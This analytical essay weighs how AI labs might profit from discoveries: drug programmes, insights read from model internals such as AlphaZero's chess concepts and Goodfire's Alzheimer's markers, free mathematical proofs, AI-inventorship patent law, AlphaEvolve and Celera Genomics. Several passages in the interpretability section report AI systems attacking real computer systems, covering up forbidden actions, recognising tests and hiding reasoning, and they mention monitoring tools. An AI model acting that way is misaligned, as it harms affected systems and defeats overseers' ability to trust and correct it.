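OpenAI's royalty idea avoids direct competition with its customer, since OpenAI would earn more when that customer did well. It could still deter other customers. If OpenAI had a royalty on a Novo obesity drug, for example, Lilly might hesitate to use OpenAI's models to develop a competing drug.

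### Neglected diseases

To limit competition with its customers, Anthropic chooses diseases they have mostly left alone. Drug companies have little reason to object to a competitor in a market they don't want, and they may benefit if Anthropic's programmes reveal where Claude needs to improve. Anthropic says it runs these programmes because it can best find the bottlenecks if it can "get deeply involved in real drug programs", as quoted in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026).

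The drawback is that when drug companies ignore a disease, it is usually because treating it wouldn't be profitable. Some of these diseases are common but affect people who can't afford a high price, and others affect very few people. If a muscular dystrophy has 1,000 patients in rich countries, and half of them receive a drug at $300,000 a year, sales come to $150 million a year. Trials for a rare disease cost less because they are smaller, but animal safety studies and manufacturing processes don't get much cheaper with fewer patients.

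Drugs for rare diseases occasionally earn a lot of money. Sarepta Therapeutics charges $3.2 million for Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne, and sold about $820 million worth of it in 2024. But Duchenne is the most common of these diseases in children, and the rarer ones offer less revenue. When a company wins approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease, the United States has also given it a voucher for faster review of another drug. Companies can sell these vouchers, often for $100 million or more. Congress has let the program lapse before, so Anthropic can't count on it for a drug that might win approval in the 2030s.

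If the early programmes succeed, Anthropic will have trained staff, a laboratory and a good reason to try something more profitable. It also now has public shareholders, and acknowledges in its prospectus that pursuing AI's wider benefits is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". A move into cancer or obesity drugs would bring back the conflict with customers.

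For now, drug income would only add to what both labs earn from access. OpenAI can collect a royalty only if a customer uses its models. Anthropic uses Claude to look for drugs while also selling access to it. It has also set up a verification programme that lets trusted institutions use its most powerful models for biology under looser safety restrictions. Neither lab has proposed withholding a model from customers and relying on income from its discoveries instead.

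## Insights read out of a model: AlphaZero's chess concepts and Goodfire's Alzheimer's markers

The AI companies described so far earn money by running their models. Isomorphic and its customers don't need to know why its IsoDDE model produced a particular molecule, because a laboratory can test whether the molecule works.

A lab can also learn by examining the model itself. If a network can recognise Alzheimer's disease in a blood sample, researchers can study its internal activity to find which feature of the blood indicates the disease, then test for that feature without the network. This gives them a fact about the disease rather than a design. Microscope AI relies entirely on this approach.

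The best evidence that people can learn something new from a model's internals comes from research on AlphaZero's chess concepts, which had no commercial aim. Goodfire's Alzheimer's markers are a real example that is closer to a product, but still a long way from one.

### How researchers found AlphaZero's concepts

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess purely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. It therefore probably encodes chess concepts that people don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of these concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

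When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each of its thousands of artificial neurons takes a numerical value. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in these numbers, meaning a set of weights. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weight and adding up the results measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can work out the weights for a familiar concept, such as control of the centre, from labelled examples, but they can't label examples of a concept that nobody knows.

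The researchers got round this by using AlphaZero's planning. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and picks the one it rates highest. They compared that line of play with an inferior one from the same search, and looked for weights v such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) contains the neurons' values along the chosen line and z⁻(t) their values along the inferior one. In other words, the concept must be at least as present in the good plan as in the bad one all the way through. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many sets of weights meet this condition, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total size, which sets most weights to zero and leaves out irrelevant neurons.

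The researchers applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. Those positions were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried teaching each concept to an early version of AlphaZero, which initially agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated it. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. They also compared it with an early version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to make sure it had learned more than general chess skill. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

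To check for novelty, the researchers then ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games reproduced the concept's weights more accurately than the activity from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

### Teaching the grandmasters

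The four grandmasters in the study were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
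| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Schut and colleagues report the fourth gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Together the players raised their score from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up its queen several moves later and still come out better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

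These are large gains for players who had little left to learn, but the study doesn't establish what caused them. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, and the researchers used its internals only to choose which positions to show them. A fair test would compare the grandmasters with players who had studied an ordinary selection of AlphaZero's positions. The researchers made that comparison for the AI student but not for the people. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to this.

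People can learn a great deal from a model's outputs alone. In a review of Hubinger's 2019 post on microscope AI, Daniel Filan observed that Go players had changed their views on corner play by studying the moves of strong programs. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from examining a program's internals.

The chess concepts would also be awkward to sell because the method doesn't put them into words, so a customer would be buying a set of puzzles. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of the concepts but warned that these might not capture the whole idea.

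### What the Alzheimer's model had noticed

Thomas McGrath, one of the study's authors, later joined Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies how AI models work internally. In January 2026 Goodfire published a finding, much easier to put into words, about a model built by Prima Mente, a company that works on brain diseases.

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, on these fragments and on DNA from whole cells. The data included methylation, chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente then added a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to tell whether a person has Alzheimer's. It trained the classifier on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease.

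Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* explains how its researchers worked out what the classifier was using. They first trained small models to recover facts about a DNA fragment from Pleiades's activity. These models recovered the fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from. The results showed what information was available to the classifier, but not which parts mattered to the diagnosis.

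To do that, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into components, only a few of which are active at once. They calculated how much each component affected the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers use fragment length, but nobody had systematically studied it in Alzheimer's. It could plausibly matter because cells wind their DNA around protein spools, and how a cell dies affects where the DNA gets cut. Pleiades also seemed to represent certain lengths in a special way, including 167 letters, the usual length of DNA around one spool plus the stretch that links it to the next.

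### Testing the signal without the model

To check the finding, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. Goodfire took seven measures, such as the average length and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 measurements, it kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the original 81 people, then tested the classifier on 25 people from another study. For comparison, it did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

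The scores below give the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length looks much better than the other two, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap heavily. Length does seem to carry some information, since even the bottom of its interval is above 0.5. The final classifier scored only 0.51 on Parkinson's patients, which suggests that it doesn't respond to just any brain disease.

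The signal might still come from how people handled the blood. If patients' samples waited longer in the laboratory than healthy people's, for instance, more of their blood cells would break down and release DNA. The second study makes this less likely because its samples came from a different collection, but only experiments can establish a biological cause. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and says validation in larger groups is under way. Prima Mente is also running studies that follow people over time, according to the trade magazine GEN.

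A score of 0.78 would not be good enough for screening. A test with that score might catch 70% of patients while wrongly flagging 30% of healthy people. Among 1,000 older people, 100 of whom had Alzheimer's, it would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 270, so roughly four out of five positive results would be wrong.

A fragment-length test would also face competition. In May 2025 the FDA cleared a blood test, made by the Japanese company Fujirebio, that measures two proteins in people who already have symptoms. In a study of 499 such people, about 92% of positive results agreed with brain scans or spinal fluid tests. A fragment-length test would have to be cheaper, detect the disease earlier, or add information that the protein test doesn't provide.

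### Who owns the finding, and who pays Goodfire

Neither company appears to have said who owns the fragment-length finding or whether anyone has paid for it. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer. Prima Mente wanted help choosing which of thousands of possible markers to test in the laboratory, finding drug targets, and improving its model. If Prima Mente paid for that help, Goodfire earned money from a service, and any income from a blood test would depend on a separate agreement.

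That fits what is known of Goodfire's business. On its web page *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*, Goodfire asks companies that train or fine-tune models to get in touch. It has also raised money from investors including Anthropic, but does not appear to have published its revenue.

Prima Mente has won prize money for a different product, a system of virtual cells called Parthenon, which researchers will be able to use for free. AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* describes the competition.

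In 2026 OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That is the largest sum publicly connected with Goodfire. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches that summer, and Altman spoke to Goodfire several times. OpenAI apparently wanted Goodfire's ability to explain models, not its medical work. That ability is worth most to a company that has a model it doesn't understand.

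Selling the insight itself is difficult because the law gives facts little protection. In 2015 a US appeals court struck down Sequenom's patent on detecting fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood because the DNA was there naturally. In 2020 the same court upheld patents on separating shorter fetal fragments from longer maternal ones because these covered a way of preparing a sample. A company could perhaps patent a laboratory procedure for an Alzheimer's test in the same way. But a competitor might not need the procedure, since Goodfire has made public what to look for and ordinary sequencing can already reveal fragment lengths.

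Prima Mente might do better to keep Pleiades private and charge for running it on blood samples, since Goodfire says the full classifier performs about as well as leading protein markers. Prima Mente would then be selling the model's outputs, and studying its internals would mainly help improve the model and persuade doctors to trust it.

### People limit the supply

Divergence Labs could screen its 35,000 antibody designs without understanding any of them, but an insight requires somebody to recognise a pattern as interesting, turn it into a claim about the world, and design a way to test it.

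Suppose a lab wants to earn $1 billion a year from insights, and drug companies will pay $5 million for each one that passes testing. The lab would need to sell 200 a year. If one in ten passes, people must interpret and test 2,000. If each team could handle four a year, that would take 500 teams, each with specialists in both the science and the study of neural networks. The price and success rate are invented, but the number of teams would have to grow with the income, whereas OpenAI can serve another million subscribers mostly by adding computers.

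The most valuable insights may also take the longest to understand. In a comment on the 2019 post, Olah expected models to develop ideas that would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them but would take more and more effort to understand. Chess provides some support for this. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that a grandmaster-level model's early layers represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while the deeper layers, which were responsible for its superior play, represented them with only 50% to 65% accuracy.

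Researchers also haven't managed to explain a large model completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Smith, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team's leader gave one reason in a talk (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). He pointed to work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognized that it was being tested, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

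Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what the models were "thinking". Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less reliable guide to how they reached a decision.

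This change matters less for selling insights than for Hubinger's strict version of microscope AI, which would require developers to check the whole model for optimisation. Goodfire explained only a small part of Pleiades, and nine components were enough to suggest a new marker. But the change also means that people who could be looking for disease markers are busy finding out why models misbehave, and OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests that labs will pay a lot for them.

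### Translating activity into text

Better tools could reduce human work. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using natural language autoencoders. Lindsey considers this kind of translation more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

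Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies which words best match the concepts active partway through a model. In preliminary work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts a model's activity into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor results. It was better than the original at finding intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning, such as an unstated step between a question and its answer.

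Cammarata, who named microscope AI and now works at Goodfire, is more optimistic than most. In October 2026 he argued in a 26,000-word blog post that neural networks may be easier to understand than people thought. The post drew praise and scepticism from other researchers, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarised by Newsroom America. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

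If these tools keep improving, one scientist might read through thousands of candidate insights in the time it now takes to decipher a few. The tools should work best on frontier models, which already use language. Pleiades has no language to translate into, and AlphaZero's concepts may not correspond to any existing words. But frontier models can also explain much of what they have learned when prompted, so reading their internals is useful mainly for what they can't or won't explain.

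Translation also brings back some of the risk that microscope AI was supposed to avoid. When Claude describes its own activity, the description is another output, and it could be wrong or misleading. Scientists can guard against this by testing each claim independently, as Goodfire did with fragment length, but for a claim about Alzheimer's that still means collecting blood from hundreds of people.

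## Mathematical and algorithmic results: valuable but hard to sell

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, including some of the most famous, and published the solutions for free. Most of the solutions came from internal models that no customer could use at the time. The labs made these discoveries far faster than anyone can test a drug, but earned no discovery revenue from them.

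### What the labs published, and why

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow in three dimensions to break down in a finite time. The question was one of six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, running on a model unavailable to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Alongside *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI released the written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

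The prize would not have covered the cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told reporters solving the problem took "millions of dollars". Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives an estimate of at least $10 million. Willison calculates that the agents' output on all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, or about $6.5 million. OpenAI will not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

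Four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 more problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each problem it solved or partly solved cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The best-known result in the set, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from a separate procedure and probably cost much more.

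Anthropic's results followed in November. On the 20th, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He posted millions of lines of Lean code, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Ten days later, the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models produced the research, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). One paper describes a new quantum attack that is far too slow to threaten the systems in use. The other three strengthen confidence in a slower alternative to those systems.

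On 2 December Anthropic published an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic released the work under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and use it, even commercially, and also covers any patents Anthropic might hold on it.

The labs gained publicity and a hard test of their models. OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes effort as an evaluation of its internal model, and Daily Baltic reports that it wanted recognition for the model's success instead of the prize money. In October OpenAI said it was working to release the model behind the new results, so the proofs were partly an advertisement for model access. That was probably their most profitable use, since the prize was $1 million and Anthropic took in about that much revenue every sixteen minutes in the first half of 2026.

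Publishing also got the result checked for free. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the group rebuilt the proof and ran it through three independent checking programs.

Some of the publicity was bad. Axios reports that OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours that somebody else had solved two Millennium problems, and that the dispute over credit led people to ask whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools on unpublished work. Drug companies have the same reason to worry when Anthropic develops its own drugs.

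A lab that wanted the prize money would have to publish its proof in a peer-reviewed journal and then wait through two years of scrutiny, according to Daily Baltic. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends this slow process because the prize depends on both the proof's correctness and its broad acceptance by people who understand it. The Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, so understanding it may take a long time.

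It is also unclear who else would pay. The zeta function result is a historic advance in number theory, but Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as "none". It removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, such as tests for whether a number is prime, but the randomized versions were already fast. Companies and governments have more reason to pay for algorithms and attacks on encryption, because they would save or lose substantial sums depending on who had them.

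### Arrow's disclosure problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why information is hard to sell even when it is valuable. A buyer doesn't know what it is worth until he has it, and by then, Arrow wrote, "he has in effect acquired it without cost".

Suppose a lab's model finds a better way to assign jobs to computers, which would save a cloud company $20 million. The lab asks for $5 million. The cloud company's head of engineering has heard many such pitches and thinks one in ten is true, so she will pay at most $2 million before seeing the method. The lab knows the method works, so it refuses. To convince her, it shows her the method, which fits on one page. She now knows it is worth $20 million, but her engineers can implement it that afternoon, so she has no reason to pay even $2 million.

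A confidentiality agreement could help, but a potential buyer may refuse to sign one. If the buyer's engineers are already working on something similar, signing could expose the company to a lawsuit when they finish. If the buyer signs and then uses the method, the lab may never find out, because the program runs inside the buyer's data centres.

The lab would do better to demonstrate the result without revealing the method. The cloud company gives the lab a record of last month's jobs. The lab runs its method privately and returns only the assignments, which the company compares with its own. Once the company has seen the saving, the two sides can settle on a price between nothing and $20 million. This works when the buyer can measure the benefit from the output alone.

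A theorem is harder to demonstrate this way, because users often only need to know that it is true. An engineer who wants to rely on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't need to read the proof. The lab would give away most of the practical value by announcing what it was selling.

A lab that privately offers a result to a few buyers also reveals that the problem can be solved. If one of them has access to a comparable model, or tells someone who does, the lab could lose its exclusive discovery within a week. The rumours about the Millennium problems contained no proof, but they helped persuade OpenAI to start looking, and its agents solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours.

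Attacks on encryption are the easiest results in this group to sell, and the most dangerous to sell. A spy agency might pay a great deal for one if nobody else knew about it. A market already exists for secret software flaws. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. A lab that sold an attack on an encryption method in this market would leave everyone who relied on that method exposed.

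Anthropic has published its cryptography results rather than selling them. When one of its researchers used a Claude model to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July. It sent drafts of the lattice papers to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before releasing them. Even so, Otto writes that by the weekend before publication, rumours were spreading online that a lab had broken widely used encryption. Keeping such a result secret through a long negotiation would be difficult.

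### Why nobody can patent a theorem

Patents solve Arrow's problem for drugs but not for mathematics, which can't be patented. A lab can show a patented molecule to every possible buyer without losing control of it.

US patent law covers new and useful processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. The Supreme Court has long held that laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas can't be patented, and it treats mathematical truths the same way. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Court refused two Bell Labs inventors a patent on a method of converting one form of binary number into another. The Court reasoned that the method had no substantial use except on a computer, so a patent would in practice have given the inventors the formula itself, and anyone who later found a new use for it would have had to pay them.

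A practical process that uses mathematics can still be patented. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court allowed a patent on a way of curing rubber in which a computer repeatedly used a well-known equation to recalculate when to open the mould. The inventors couldn't stop anyone from using the equation for something else. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Court made software patents harder to get by ruling that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. The European Patent Convention similarly excludes mathematical methods "as such" but allows patents on technical applications of them.

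A lab could not patent the solution to the invariant subspace problem. It might patent a faster video compression method based on a new theorem, but a competitor could use the same theorem to design a different method.

Some algorithms have made their owners a lot of money. Stanford University held the patent on PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, and licensed it to Google in return for shares that it later sold for $336 million. This is a good but unusual precedent for a lab that sells discoveries, because PageRank's inventors, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, founded the company that used it, so Stanford didn't have to convince a sceptical buyer. Stanford was also paid in shares instead of cash, and most of the money came from Google's success in building a search and advertising business.

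### When a model is the inventor

Drugs and materials are patentable, but only if a human being invented them.

The main US case on AI inventorship is *Thaler v. Vidal*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor and said that he had contributed nothing to either idea. In 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read to mean a human being. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

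The US patent office has since issued two sets of guidance on the question the court left open. The first, in February 2024, required a person to have contributed significantly to the invention, using the test courts apply to decide who on a human team counts as a joint inventor. In November 2025 the office replaced it with guidance that treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the joint-inventor test only when more than one person is involved. A person working with a model must meet the ordinary requirement of conception, which is to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in her own mind.

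That sounds easier for AI companies, but it doesn't settle what happens when the person contributes very little. Suppose a lab's chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The model designs 5,000, picks ten, orders them from a contract laboratory, reads the test results and identifies one that works. US courts have held that to conceive of a chemical compound, a person must know its structure and a way to make it. The chemist knows both, but only because the model supplied them. A court might decide that she invented the molecule using a sophisticated tool, or that the model invented it and she only read the result.

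The lab would probably get its patent, because examiners normally accept the inventors named in an application. The risk comes years later, when the drug is selling well and a generic drug company wants to copy it. Naming the wrong inventor can invalidate a US patent, so the generic company would demand the model's logs, which might show who proposed what in far more detail than a chemist's notebook. No US appeals court appears to have ruled on such a case yet, and a buyer will want to pay less for a licence if the patent might not survive a court challenge.

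Europe also requires a human inventor but is less strict about what that person must have contributed. The European Patent Office's Board of Appeal refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in 2021, and the UK Supreme Court did the same in 2023. But the European office does not check whether the person named is the true inventor, and the board said it knew of no case law that would stop the owner or user of such a machine from naming himself. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. Competitors in Europe also generally can't challenge a patent just because it names the wrong person. Usually only someone who claims to be the rightful owner can do that, and a model can't make that claim.

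In the United States, the obvious way to protect a patent is to have chemists do some of the inventing and record what they did. If a chemist changes part of a molecule to make it safer for the liver, she has conceived of the new version. This costs almost nothing compared with a clinical trial, but it limits how much the lab can automate. If models become much better than chemists, the lab may have to choose between the best molecule and the one with the safest patent.

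Drugs have some further protection. A company can patent a dose or a new use that its doctors worked out during trials. US law also generally delays generic copies of a new small-molecule drug for at least five years after approval, and copies of a biological drug for twelve, regardless of who invented it. This delay protects less than a strong patent would but is still valuable, and a battery material has no equivalent if its patent fails.

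### How little innovators keep

Even when patents work, most of the benefit of an innovation usually goes to people other than the innovator. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers.

Nordhaus estimated innovators' share of the gains from innovation by examining how prices and profits moved with productivity in American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001. If competitors immediately copy an innovation that makes a product cheaper to produce, the price falls by the full saving and customers get all the gains. If the innovator can keep competitors out, the price falls by less and the innovator makes extra profit. He estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gains and that this advantage shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired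 and competitors caught up.

If an innovation saves the economy $100 million a year indefinitely, the innovator would get $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million by the eleventh. Discounted at 9% a year, the innovator's income is worth about $24 million today, or 2.2% of the total saving, which is worth about $1.1 billion.

The estimate is an average over the whole economy, and it counts only profits above a normal return on the money invested. A company with the only drug for a disease keeps far more of the value while its patent lasts, whereas a lab that publishes a theorem keeps nothing directly. Still, the figure shows that a discovery can be worth billions to the world without earning enough to support the lab that made it. It also suggests that the benefits of innovation go mainly to the people who use it.

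### AlphaEvolve

A lab that uses a discovery in its own operations needs no buyer and no patent, and it can keep the method secret for as long as it likes. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system announced in May 2025 that improves computer programs.

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It stores the good ones and includes them as examples in later prompts to Gemini, and the programs improve over many rounds. The method suits problems where a computer can score an answer quickly, so it avoids the years of testing that delay drugs and materials.

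AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing which machine in Google's data centres should take each job. Jobs need both processing power and memory, so if a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors can't be used. Engineers tested the formula on a simulation of past workloads before putting it into use. Google says the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. It had been running for more than a year when the company announced it.

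Google gave no dollar value for the saving, but it can be roughly estimated. Alphabet recorded about $15 billion of depreciation in 2024, the yearly cost of its buildings and equipment wearing out, mostly for servers and data centres. Google's data centres used about 31 million megawatt-hours of electricity that year, which would cost around $2 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour. Saving 0.7% of the combined $17 billion would be worth about $120 million a year. The true figure could be lower, because the total includes offices and the formula may free up more ordinary processors than expensive AI chips. The saving should also be growing, since Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $52 billion in 2024 to $91 billion in 2025.

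For comparison, Lilly and Novartis together made one-time upfront payments of $82.5 million to Isomorphic. AlphaEvolve's formula probably saves Google more than that every year, and Google didn't have to persuade anyone that it worked.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying huge grids of numbers, which the software first cuts into smaller blocks that fit on the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks, which made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That would save $5 million on a training run that used $500 million of computing. The saving would recur with each new model for as long as the rule suited Google's chips, but it is much smaller than the saving from the scheduling formula.

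AlphaEvolve also found new mathematics, including a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications instead of 49. DeepMind published that result for free. It also published the scheduling formula in its paper after using it privately for more than a year. The formula was tailored to Google's own machines and workloads, so competitors probably gained little from its publication.

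Savings of this kind can't exceed the bill they reduce. The 0.7% is valuable to Google because search, YouTube and its cloud business already pay for an enormous number of computers. A lab with no customers would have a much smaller bill to cut, and would still need other income to pay the rest. Trading is one way to use a discovery privately without this limit, since the profits come from the market. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer used its trading profits to fund the AI lab DeepSeek.

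In December 2025, Google's cloud division also began selling selected businesses access to AlphaEvolve. Each customer supplies its own starting program and a program to score the results. This avoids Arrow's problem because the customer pays for the search before there is any discovery to reveal, then uses its scoring program to measure what the discovery is worth.

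## Celera Genomics: selling information against a free rival

After OpenAI and Anthropic gave their proofs away, nobody else could sell them. Celera Genomics, an American company founded in 1998, faced this problem with the human genome. It sold genetic data to drug companies while a publicly funded project put the same kind of data online for free, and its customers knew roughly when the free version would be complete.

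### A race against daily releases

The Human Genome Project, funded mainly by the US government and the British charity Wellcome, began in 1990 and aimed to work out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, its laboratories agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours.

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and PE Corporation, an instrument maker later renamed Applera, launched Celera to sequence the human genome in three years. Celera broke DNA at random into small pieces, read them with automated machines, and used computers to put them in order. Venter's *Prepared Statement* to a congressional committee in 2000 describes the goal as "an information company" that would sell subscriptions to researchers in industry and universities.

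The public project responded by bringing its completion date forward to 2003 and adding a rough draft to its schedule before then. Both sides published drafts in February 2001, with virtually the same results, according to Huggett (2001). Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome. The public project continued and by 2003 had covered every gene in Celera's draft.

Free release also helped Celera, which could combine the public data with its own. The public project couldn't do the same because Celera's terms barred anyone from redistributing its data.

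### Paying for a head start

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) cites reports that drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year, while universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Academics could also use the data for free but could download only a million DNA letters a week, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* (2005). About 25 companies and 200 academic institutions subscribed at the peak. Companies had to negotiate a licence to turn the data into a product.

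Venter said Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia & Upjohn had signed up knowing the data would be public within two years. Williams quotes him as saying, "They didn't want to wait for it."

A head start loses value as the free release approaches. A drug company that gains $1 million a month from early access would pay at most $24 million for it when the free version is two years away, and at most $6 million when the free version is six months away. Celera tried to slow this decline by adding the mouse genome, notes on what genes do, and software for searching the data.

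Investors were nervous about the free rival. Celera's shares reached $250 in early 2000, according to BioSpace's *Celera Gives Away Genome Information* (2005). That March, Bill Clinton and Tony Blair said that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw genome data, and the shares fell by about a fifth in a day. In June, Celera announced that it had assembled the human genome. The next day, it signed the biotech company Immunex to a five-year deal that an analyst valued at $25 million to $50 million. The shares still fell 12.7% that day, to $99.50, according to Pihl-Carey of the news service BioWorld.

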